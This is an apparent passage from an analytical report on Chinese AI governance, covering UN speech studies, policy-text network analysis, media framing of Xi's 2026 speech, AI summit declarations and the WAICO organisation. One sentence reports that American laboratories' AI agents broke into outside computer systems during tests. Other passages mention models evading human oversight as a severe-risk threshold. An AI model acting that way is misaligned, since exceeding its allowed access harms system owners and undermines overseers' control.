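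Official texts are good evidence of what Chinese officials are allowed to say. After July 2026, a Chinese scientist who warns about loss of control can quote the president, which was harder before. The texts also show which demands China repeats to every audience: a role for the UN, respect for national differences and fewer barriers to technology. But they are poor evidence of what China does, and Huang gives the clearest reason. In 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration that called for an end to mass surveillance, which would have banned China's own practices.

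A text deserves more credit when officials inside China have to act on it. Two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, Gao Lin, who headed the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, spoke at a meeting of TC260. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, he proposed that standards writers use the Initiative as their guiding framework. Ten months later, TC260 published its first safety framework, which refers to the Initiative.

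## What studies of speeches, policies and news coverage find

Some researchers have counted themes or words across hundreds of speeches, laws and news articles. This makes it harder to select only the passages that suit an argument, which is easy when reading official texts one at a time. But researchers still have to decide what to count, and some of their conclusions depend heavily on those decisions.

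### Chinese diplomats at the United Nations

In *Framing AI at the UN*, a brief published at the University of Lodz in Poland, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) examined 794 documents containing speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. They took the Chinese texts from the website of China's UN mission and used MAXQDA, a text-analysis program, to mark passages with one or more of seven codes: development, society, economy, governance, AI, security (including military matters), and "hegemony & West". Two codes on the same passage count as one co-occurrence. For example, a sentence about training African engineers to use AI would presumably be coded for both AI and development, which adds one co-occurrence for that pair.

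AI was a minor subject, with 322 of the 8,451 coded segments. It had 412 co-occurrences with the other six themes.

| Theme | Share of all coded segments | Share of co-occurrences with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 32.7% | 40.0% (165) |
| Governance | 7.6% | 29.4% (121) |
| Security | 22.8% | 13.1% (54) |
| Society | 22.9% | 8.7% (36) |
| Economy | 7.3% | 7.0% (29) |
| Hegemony and the West | 2.7% | 1.7% (7) |

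The percentages in the right-hand column are shares of the 412 co-occurrences, and a segment about AI, development and governance counts as two of these. The 40% in the first row is therefore not the share of the diplomats' AI segments that concerned development. As shares of the 322 AI segments, development comes to about 51% and security to about 17%, provided that no segment was counted twice under the same topic.

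Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło emphasise the link with development, but Chinese diplomats talk about development whatever the subject, and its share rises only modestly when they turn to AI. Governance stands out more, since its share among the AI links is almost four times its share of all segments. Chinese diplomats at the UN therefore talk about the need for rules much more often when the subject is AI than they do in general, though the code doesn't show what kind of rules they mean. Wang Yi's 2024 speech, which the brief quotes at length, counts capacity building as part of governance, so a passage coded as governance may be about training courses.

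The figure for security is harder to interpret. Many UN speeches are about wars, which raises the usual share of security and makes its share in discussions of AI look low by comparison. There is also no separate code for safety. A demand that AI stay under human control could have been coded as security or governance, and the paper does not include the rule for deciding between them. So the 13.1% cannot be used to measure how much Chinese diplomats worry about accidents or loss of control.

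The smallest category, "hegemony & West", has 196 segments in the text but 232 in the table. The authors also write that adding references to the United States raises the total "from 415 to 648". The 415 may be the number of American references alone, since 415 and 232 make 647, but this is a guess. With the United States included, co-occurrences with AI rise from seven to eight, and the authors conclude that AI stays largely outside the language of great-power rivalry.

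That conclusion depends on what the coders counted as criticism of the West, though not on which total is right. Elsewhere the brief quotes speeches on AI that attack "small circles", decoupling, and rules that a few countries impose on the rest. It interprets these passages as criticism of the West, surely correctly. If the coders left out such remarks because the speaker named nobody, the seven co-occurrences include only open accusations. The brief reports no test of whether a second coder would have made the same choices. It also pools the two years, and every speech it quotes with a date is from 2024, so it cannot show whether the language changed.

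The brief's main claim, by Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, is that Chinese diplomats deliberately leave terms such as "fairness" and "people-centred" vague because vague principles attract developing countries, commit China to no legal standard and limit outside scrutiny. The counts can't support this claim, because a code records what a passage is about, not how precise it is. The quotations do contain vague wording, but they don't show whether the writer was being strategic or just repeating an approved formula. The brief also doesn't code any other country's speeches. UN texts often have to pass by consensus, which rewards wording that nobody can object to, so French or Brazilian diplomats might be just as vague.

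Their point about omissions has a similar weakness. They write that Chinese diplomats avoid surveillance, data governance and enforcement, but none of the seven codes covers these subjects, so the finding comes from their own reading. That reading matches the official documents on surveillance and enforcement. Proving intent would require other evidence, such as negotiating drafts in which Chinese delegates struck out precise wording. The lack of numbers on safety in the official texts could equally reflect a strategy of vagueness or the fact that Chinese officials had not yet agreed on what to do about safety.

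### "Safety" in Chinese, American and European policy texts

Unlike the Lodz brief, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compare official texts on AI from China, the United States and the European Union, dated 2023 to 2025. They argue that the three governments use the same words while regulating different things. Their argument is close to Colville's about *anquan*, but they add statistics. They name three texts as examples: the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110 (President Biden's order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025) and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They don't give a full list or say how many documents they analysed.

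The researchers built a network of words for each jurisdiction. A program first cleaned the texts and joined fixed expressions such as "high risk" into single terms. Because Chinese has no spaces between words, another program split the Chinese texts into words with the help of a dictionary of more than 200 policy terms. The researchers then moved a 15-term window along each text, recorded which terms appeared in it together, and linked those that did so more often than chance would predict.

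The measure of "more often than chance" is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two terms *x* and *y*, with P standing for the share of windows that contain them, the formula is:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

The score is 0 when two terms appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they only ever appear together. The figures for the American texts imply about 2,000 windows. "Safety" appears in 280 of these and "robustness" in 15, so by chance they would share about two. They share 14, which gives a score of 0.383. Guo and Zhang removed links with low scores but kept those involving some terms, including "AI" and "safety", if the raw counts were high enough.

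Guo and Zhang use two further measures of a term's place in the network. Degree centrality is the share of other terms that a term links to directly, and they take the highest-scoring terms to show what a government sees as the problem. They treat eigenvector centrality, which is high when a term's neighbours are themselves well connected, as a sign of where power is exercised, though this is a bold interpretation of a statistic about word positions.

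In the European network, "high risk" has the highest degree centrality. The most influential terms are "conformity assessment", the check that a product meets legal requirements, and "notified body", an organisation that carries out such checks. "Safety" is closest to "health" (0.517). In the American network, "risk" has the highest degree centrality, and influence is spread over education, employment and finance. "Safety" is closest to "robustness" and "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese network, *anquan* has the highest degree centrality, and the influential terms concern generated content and its labelling. *Anquan* is closest to "stability" (0.242), "testing" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225).

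Guo and Zhang conclude that EU officials govern AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system to make reliable, and Chinese officials as part of society's infrastructure, which the state has to keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability". They argue that even if the governments want to coordinate and agree on values, they fail because they have no common object to coordinate on. They recommend working on ways to translate between the three systems and expect little from universal principles. The mutual recognition of safety assessments that China proposed in 2025 would be one such translation. If Guo and Zhang are right, it will be difficult, because a Chinese certificate might cover things that no European authority had asked about.

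The numbers support only part of this argument. The European result is solid, since "health" and "safety" share 715 windows, no doubt because the AI Act repeatedly uses the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". The American result is weak evidence of how the American government understands safety, because "robustness" and "reliability" each seem to occur only once in the American texts, perhaps in the same sentence. A single mention of a word falls into 15 successive windows as the window moves along a text, and each word's total is 15.

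The Chinese result rests on more evidence, with about nine mentions of "stability", nearly all of them close to *anquan*. Guo and Zhang take this as confirmation that *anquan* in practice means keeping social order. But the Chinese word for stability, *wending* (稳定), also describes machines and services that keep working. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for instance, require providers to offer a "safe, stable and continuous" service (安全、稳定、持续), where "stable" means much the same as the American "reliable". Guo and Zhang's argument depends on distinguishing these two senses, which a program that counts neighbouring words cannot do.

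Guo and Zhang also call *anquan* a "super-node", the only term that connects the technical and political vocabularies. Yet "safety" has the same degree centrality, 0.286, in all three networks. They also report betweenness, which measures how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others and is closer to what "connecting" means. *Anquan* has a betweenness of 0.051, compared with 0.286 for "algorithm".

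The choice of documents could also have produced some of the differences. The AI Act is a product law, so it naturally contains many product terms. Labelling will look central to Chinese governance if the Chinese texts include a labelling rule, and without a list of the texts, outsiders cannot check how much weight such a rule had. It is still plausible that content dominates the Chinese network, because Colville, Sheehan and Singer all reached the same conclusion by reading the binding rules.

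The study is of little use for frontier safety. Neither the fifty or so terms in the Chinese network nor those in the American and European ones include "weapon" or "loss of control". Governments with incompatible legal categories can also run the same test, since laboratories in London and Shanghai can both ask a model for help with a pathogen. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts describe an ideal and that practice may differ.

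### How news media write about AI

Diplomats and regulators write for specialists, but most people, in China and elsewhere, learn about AI partly from the news. The best comparison of news coverage includes only English-language outlets.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They used a language model to find those that were actually about AI, which left 8,924, and added 1,000 rejected articles per region for comparison. They then asked two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each article in a sentence, reduce it to two or three keywords, and rate the article as positive, neutral or negative. They classed keywords about risk, ethics, regulation or harm as "caution"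 and those about progress, opportunity or growth as "innovation".

North American outlets emphasised scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, while development, prosperity and cooperation were more common elsewhere. Piper and Pearman estimate that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, against 12.8% to 14.7% in the other three regions. This gap is weak evidence that Americans and Canadians worry more about AI, because the North American comparison articles were even more likely to be negative, at 40.8% against 14.9% to 24.5% elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for an article's general tone, the North American lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

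So a large part of the caution in North American coverage is a habit of North American journalism. Chinese outlets were negative about AI roughly as rarely as Indian and Middle Eastern ones, which work under different governments and have no duty to promote a Chinese slogan. Party control may well explain the optimism of Chinese coverage, but the optimism alone is not enough to prove that it does.

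One weakness of the method is that GPT-4o and Gemini agreed only slightly to moderately on which keywords mattered most, although human readers who checked the keywords for 100 articles found 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. The sample also ends before DeepSeek became famous and before most of the official texts on loss of control appeared.

English-language state media are also an unusual sample of Chinese journalism. According to the China Media Project, China Daily's 2025 social responsibility report lists communication with foreigners among the paper's political responsibilities. A count of its articles shows what the Party wants foreigners to read about AI, but not what people in China read about it.

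Other studies find the same optimism but give less detail on AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, summarises Van Noort's 2024 content analysis of media aligned with the Chinese state, which found national pride and optimism throughout and almost no framing of AI as a risk. Liu (2025), in *Tech Powerhouse or Tech Threat?*, compared how China Daily and The New York Times covered Chinese science and technology in general. The New York Times credited China with prowess and determination and presented its products as useful, but it also portrayed Chinese technology as unethical, worrying or second-rate.

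Xinhua's positive tone predates the current interest in AI. *Computer-Assisted Text Analysis for Social Science* (2018) describes a comparison of Xinhua with four other news sources, in which Xinhua was more positive about economic growth and wrote much less about Falun Gong, a banned religious group, than the Associated Press or Agence France-Presse did. Researchers who find Xinhua upbeat about AI should therefore check whether it is more upbeat about AI than about other subjects. Of those cited here, only Piper and Pearman designed their study to do so.

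### Four reports of one speech

Averages over thousands of articles don't show what individual reporters include and leave out. Readers can check this for Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 by comparing any report with Xi's *Full text* (2026), the official English version. The four reports below all appeared on the day of the speech. Two are from Chinese state media: Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) and Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). The other two are AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026), published by the American broadcaster PBS, and Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order*, published by The Straits Times in Singapore.

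| Report | First paragraph | People quoted besides Xi | AI under human control | "Overstretching" national security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | the founding of WAICO | the UN secretary-general (Kazakhstan's president in paraphrase) | no | no |
| Global Times | Xi's call for a "symphony of international cooperation" | six people, all favourable | yes | yes |
| AP (Ng and Chan) | global effort on AI, and Xi's objection to "overstretching" | one consultant | no | yes |
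| Reuters (in The Straits Times) | Beijing as champion of a new AI order that challenges American influence | the same consultant | yes | no |

Xi combined a complaint about national security and a demand for human control in one paragraph. AP reported only the complaint, and Reuters reported only the demand for human control. An American who read only the AP story would have seen a trade grievance, while someone who read only Reuters would have learned that these were Xi's "clearest remarks to date on AI safety". Of the four outlets, only Global Times reported both, in a single sentence and without comment.

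Only Reuters mentioned "loss of control". It described the phrase as Xi's warning about autonomous systems that could evade human oversight, which is how Western safety researchers use it. The speech does not define the phrase, so the Western agency's report made the speech sound closer to the frontier safety agenda than its wording was.

Xinhua's report is mostly about the new organisation, and its headline credits "mankind" with creating it. The report names China and five of the other 28 founding members, and does not mention that the United States is absent. Its omission of human control seems less significant given that Xinhua put the full speech online three minutes later. That night Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) also quoted the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying that AI "could also become one of the greatest risks". Risk was therefore not a forbidden topic, although the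 same article opens with foreign leaders praising China.

The Chinese and Western reports differ more clearly in whom they quote than in which topics they cover. Neither Chinese report quotes a critic. Global Times mentions one, The Economist, which had called China's open-source AI a "trap". It presents this as "smearing" and includes a reply from a Renmin University professor, without giving the magazine's reasons. Global Times also quotes the computer scientist Zeng Yi on China's "institutional advantages" in developing AI for good. In 2023, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction.

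AP reports both sides of a dispute over "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this illicitly, and Beijing calls the accusation "groundless". But AP and Reuters relied on the same outside commentator, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who spoke about rivalry with America. Neither agency quoted a safety researcher or anyone from the developing countries that Xi had made his offers to.

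Headlines are a poor guide to how an article frames Chinese AI governance. PBS and Fortune ran the same AP story under different headlines. In the PBS headline, Xi "chides U.S. for its curbs on tech sharing", while Fortune used *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026). A researcher who coded headlines would have classified the same article once as conflict and once as cooperation.

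Chinese commentaries in the following days moved further from the risks of the technology itself. Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era* (2026) calls technology "a double-edged sword", but its examples of harm are pollution, colonial plunder and world wars, all of which it blames on Western industrialisation. The danger it describes in AI is that some countries will use it for "hegemony". A researcher coding the piece for mentions of risk would find many, but none concerns a machine that people can't control. Global Times also distributed the piece abroad as a paid press release, which also suggests that it was meant to persuade foreign readers.

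People's Daily published *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* on 23 July 2026. The commentary repeats Xi's heading that AI should be "secure and controllable" but omits the detail under it on human control and national security. It then lists clinics in Saudi Arabia, logistics in Singapore and the training places. A Gansu provincial website reprinted the text and credited it to Xinhua, so a simple count of articles would record the same commentary twice, under two authors.

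In August, People's Daily ran a pair of matching columns on its front page, which the China Media Project likens to the couplets Chinese families hang beside a door. One column was about the benefits of the Party's AI policies for people in China, and the other was about the benefits of China's work with AI for the world, above all for the Global South.

The tone towards the United States varies more than that towards AI. After the Beijing summit in May, People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation between the two countries (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). Two months later, Global Times complained of Western smears. The two papers have different roles, so this does not necessarily mean that the official line had changed.

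That summer, American laboratories' AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. None of the Chinese articles on Xi's speech mentions these incidents, though editors had an obvious opportunity to use them. This is weak evidence of how Chinese media reported the incidents, because the articles were about the speech and most appeared before the laboratories had acknowledged their part.

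## China at the United Nations, the AI summits and WAICO

Diplomatic conduct is stronger evidence than speeches or news coverage because others can hold a government to a text it has signed, though how strong depends on the text. Since 2023 China has signed the broad statements of principle from the AI summits, but it is absent from the two summit texts on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Meanwhile, it has built its own international organisation.

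### Four summits

The European Union and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023. The signatories included China, the United States, Britain, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that people might fail to control such models, partly because nobody fully understands them. They promised to study the risks together and left each country to write its own policies. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke for China and repeated a claim from Xi's Initiative, announced two weeks earlier, that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI.

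On the second day the British hosts gathered a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and the leading Western laboratories. The group agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release, which was the summit's most practical result. China took no part, but this is poor evidence that Beijing rejects testing, because Britain had chosen the group and members of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's own party were attacking him for inviting China to the summit at all.

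The Seoul summit of May 2024 is better evidence. Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU met by video without China and issued a declaration. The next day, Chinese representatives attended a wider meeting of ministers, but China did not sign the ministers' statement. Twenty-seven countries and the EU did, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, such as a model giving real help with chemical or biological weapons or evading human oversight. With these signatories, Beijing could not easily have dismissed the statement as Western. The Chinese company Zhipu accepted similar commitments at the same summit, so the idea of thresholds was not off limits in China either.

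The positions were reversed in Paris in February 2025. About sixty governments and organisations, including China, France, India and the EU, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Most of the statement concerned access, openness, jobs and energy. Signing it was a poor measure of a country's work on AI safety, since Britain had a government institute testing frontier models and China had only just launched CnAISDA, a network of existing institutions.

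More than eighty countries, including China, the United States and Britain, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and lists voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still endorse the declaration because it imposes no rules.

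| Text | China | United States | Britain | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | signed | signed | signed | recognised, without a duty to test |
| Bletchley statement on testing, 2023 | not in the group | took part | took part | governments to help test new models |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | did not sign | signed | signed | work on shared thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | signed | declined | declined | brief mention |
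| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | signed | signed | signed | voluntary initiatives |

China's record has at least two possible explanations. Chinese leaders may not want foreigners to help decide when a Chinese model is too dangerous to release. This fits the absence of a capability threshold from all of China's own international texts, even though China was free to include one. Or they may object to rules drafted by American allies in meetings that exclude China, whatever the rules contain, which fits China's complaints about exclusive groups. The four summits don't provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations. That would require a text on thresholds negotiated at the UN, where China participates fully in drafting, and no such text exists.

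### Two resolutions in 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions devoted to AI in 2024. The United States led the first, adopted on 21 March, whose title begins "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". China led the second, adopted on 1 July, on "enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building". Each country sponsored the other's resolution, and the American text had more than 120 sponsors and the Chinese one more than 140. Both resolutions passed without a vote, are non-binding and do not cover military uses.

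The American resolution is the broader of the two. It covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning, and encourages countries to test systems for risks before people use them. In it, the Assembly also calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. Much of the text is also about helping developing countries, because the United States needed their support.

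The Chinese resolution deals mainly with that help: training, infrastructure, exchanges of policy experience, and cooperation among developing countries as well as between rich and poor ones. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Chinese officials regularly call American chip controls discriminatory, but the wording is mild enough that Washington could sponsor the resolution without admitting that the demand applied to US policy.

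Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, described the two resolutions as complementary, and their texts are, since a country can test its systems and also train foreign engineers. But if each sponsor took the other's text literally, China would have to stop using some surveillance systems and the United States would have to loosen its export controls. Neither government has treated its sponsorship as a reason to do so. China's support for the human rights passage therefore deserves about as much weight as its backing for UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance.

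The resolutions are better evidence about other countries than about China. They had over 140 sponsors, more than two thirds of the UN's members, which shows that many governments want the capacity building China emphasizes. But the sponsors gave up nothing by signing on, and they did not have to accept Chinese technology, standards or leadership.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In the Pact for the Future, adopted on 22 September 2024, the General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Resolution 79/325 set the terms a year later, and was published in Russian as the UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025). The panel has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They may not tell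 governments which policies to adopt, and military AI is outside their remit.

The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China and most European countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Two of the forty members are Chinese. Song Haitao heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. The United States also has two members, the most any country may have.

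That vote is one of the clearer cases in which China backed independent work on AI risk while the United States opposed it. But supporting the panel did not require China to accept any constraint or to ask anything of DeepSeek or Alibaba, because the panel relies on existing research and has no power to demand test results from laboratories or inspect models.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit. Every UN member can attend, and companies, researchers and campaigners also take part. Participants compare policies and the chairs summarise the discussion afterwards, but the Dialogue doesn't produce binding rules. China endorsed both the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI in its 2025 Action Plan, but in July 2026 its foreign minister also signed the agreement for WAICO, a separate organisation with a headquarters,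 a membership and a programme of work.

### How WAICO came about

China's government proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Xi promoted it himself that November, in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. By June 2026 China was "stepping up preparations" and inviting all parties to join, as the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) relates. (This is the Fudan University centre also known as CGAIG.)

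Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names only six of them, including China. The next day Xi opened the World AI Conference, which drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

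MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, which makes 29 with China. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, names three Central Asian members besides Kazakhstan. Two weeks later, Dominica signed on 30 July and seven other countries signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

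| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 and 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China and twelve others, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | ten countries, including South Africa | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

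These add up to 37. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, so either one more had signed since or one was missing from the earlier notices. Other reports differ because they use old totals or combine separate signing dates. For example, Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* lists Iran among the signatories of 16 July, although Iran's ambassador signed on 31 July.

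Signing a treaty usually signals an intention to join, and a state is bound only once it has ratified or accepted the text and the treaty has entered into force. China became the first country to ratify the WAICO agreement when the Standing Committee of its legislature approved it on 6 November, in a decision published by Beijing Daily as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun still referred to the "preparatory process" and said China would now work to make the organisation operational, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Official statements that WAICO was established in July therefore describe a political founding more than a working institution.

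Russia accepted the agreement later in November. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business news site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November as the day the agreement enters into force, but a few lines later applies the same date to the Russian government decree accepting it. If the date refers to the agreement, the agreement needed very few ratifications, since China had been the first to ratify only three weeks earlier. If it refers only to the decree, WAICO may have to wait for more founders to complete their own procedures.

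### What the agreement covers

The foreign ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its task is to promote cooperation on AI and its governance, and to keep the technology developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its seat is in Shanghai. China is also the treaty's depositary, a clerical role that hosts often have, and so keeps the treaty and receives the other members' ratifications.

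Accounts from outside China are more specific about what WAICO would do. The RCC lists harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems compatible, and supporting open-source AI. Klerk.ru adds coordinating national strategies, joint research and education, and adopting AI in industry and medicine. Forum Macao, a body China set up for cooperation with Portuguese-speaking countries, emphasises unequal access to AI and a larger voice for the Global South.

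Most of these descriptions include "safe" as a quality AI should have, but none mentions tests for dangerous capabilities, governments reporting serious incidents to one another, or a threshold at which members would withhold a model. A standards programme could eventually lead to such measures. China's Action Plan proposed that countries recognise one another's safety assessments, and WAICO would be an obvious place to try this.

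The same accounts do not give WAICO's voting rule, its budget or the division of powers between its members and secretariat. These will determine how far China controls the organisation. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, for example, which China founded in Beijing a decade earlier, China holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority but not to pass anything alone. If each WAICO member had one vote, the organisation would look more equal, but it could still depend on China if China paid most of the bills, supplied most of the staff and trained most of the engineers.

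### A parallel order?

*China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*, an article on the German technology news site The Decoder, presents WAICO as a bid to build an AI governance structure "outside Western influence". The membership so far supports that description. *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*, a commentary in Singapore's Business Times, notes that no member of the G7 or the EU joined. The closest are Serbia and Georgia, which are both candidates to join the EU. By contrast, Britain, Germany, France and Italy became founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015, against American advice.

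The commentary also warns Western readers against dismissing WAICO as theatre, arguing that it can influence how countries use AI without formal authority. This is plausible. If WAICO trained officials from, say, forty countries, supplied them with open-source Chinese models and agreed technical standards with them, those officials would probably write rules that suit the models, even without a treaty requiring it. Their governments could also agree on a common position before meeting at the ITU, a UN agency where each country has one vote, and WAICO would then act as a bloc within the UN.

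China answers that WAICO fills a gap. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, argues that governance has fallen far behind the technology and is badly fragmented, and that developing countries are severely under-represented. All three complaints have some merit. The group that agreed on testing at Bletchley included no African or Latin American country. The network of AI safety institutes formed in November 2024 had one African member, Kenya, and did not include China. Western governments had thus set up selective bodies well before WAICO existed. But WAICO, with 38 members, adds to the fragmentation unless it contributes its work to bodies that all countries belong to.

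The main evidence for the view that WAICO complements the UN is that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. His remarks support that view less than Chinese coverage implies. Xinhua quoted him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, which places it in a line of Chinese proposals, and he did not describe it as part of the UN's own work. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. Supporters of WAICO can read this as praise, because most members come from outside the group of countries that usually lead on AI governance, but it could equally be a reminder that about four fifths of the UN's members have not signed. A secretary-general also has good reasons to attend a ceremony hosted by a permanent member of the Security Council without endorsing every clause of the agreement.

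References to the UN Charter don't settle the matter, because many regional organisations make them. Klerk.ru's summary goes a little further, describing the UN as the "central platform" on which WAICO relies. WAICO's conduct will be more informative. The Chinese description will hold up if WAICO sends its draft standards to the ITU for everyone to amend and reports to the Global Dialogue, but the critics will have been right if members adopt standards among themselves and then trade by them.

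In October 2026 Beijing tried to widen WAICO's membership by inviting the European Commission to join, according to a report in the Brussels publication Rapporteur that was repeated in *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, on the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az. The Commission informed experts from the member states. The invitation counts somewhat against the theory that China wants a club without the West, but China risked little by making it, and a refusal would let Chinese diplomats say that Europe had excluded itself. The EU had by then joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative from late 2025 with the stated purpose of securing AI supply chains. Washington wants its partners to depend less on some suppliers, including China. China and the United States therefore each lead a group to which the other does not belong, and neither group focuses mainly on frontier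 safety.

### What members want from it

Iran has been the most explicit. Its representatives attended what Tehran Times calls WAICO's first summit, in Beijing in November, though the Iranians named in the report rank below minister, so it may have been a preparatory meeting. They proposed a department for AI ethics within WAICO, and one of them said some other members had welcomed the idea. They also asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, and criticised "unilateral coercive measures", the phrase China used in its 2023 Initiative. A foreign ministry official accused the United States and Israel of using AI in an attack that killed 168 pupils at an Iranian school, and called on governments to counter the military use of AI.

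Iran treats safety here as protection from other states' AI, and its first practical request is for more AI of its own. Access is especially valuable to Iran, Russia and Cuba because American sanctions restrict what they can buy. Tehran Times points to another attraction, that WAICO sets no conditions "tied to political systems or values". A government that would fail a human rights test for membership elsewhere does not face one at WAICO. The lack of such conditions also makes WAICO unlikely to set limits on surveillance.

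Russia treats WAICO as one channel among several. Klerk.ru lists the UN's Global Dialogue, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and ASEAN as other places where Moscow promotes its approach to AI. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, from Russian state television, cites an earlier remark by foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova that AI will become another area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing, but it quotes no Russian argument about the risks of AI.

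Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, according to Xinhua. Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister, who is also its AI minister, to sign the agreement, which suggests real interest. The RCC, which includes Kazakhstan and five other WAICO founders, wants "balanced rules of the game" that take account of countries still building their digital capacity as well as those already ahead.

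Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa matter more to WAICO's reputation than its sanctioned members. All three are large democracies that also work with Western governments on AI. Brazil and Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Indonesia signed the Seoul statement, which China did not sign. Joining WAICO has therefore not required them to choose between China and the West. Vietnam and Indonesia, like many Asian countries, have reason to accept both Chinese training and American chips if they can get them.

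Support for WAICO looks weaker in its membership than in the speeches. More than 140 countries sponsored China's resolution on capacity building in 2024, but only 38 had signed the WAICO agreement by November 2026. By the end of July, 13 of Africa's 54 UN members had signed, as had four of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, although Xi has promised that region an AI cooperation centre. Some governments may be slow, and four months is a short time in which to join an international organisation. But the gap fits Basu's observation that developing countries accept what China offers more readily than they endorse its leadership.

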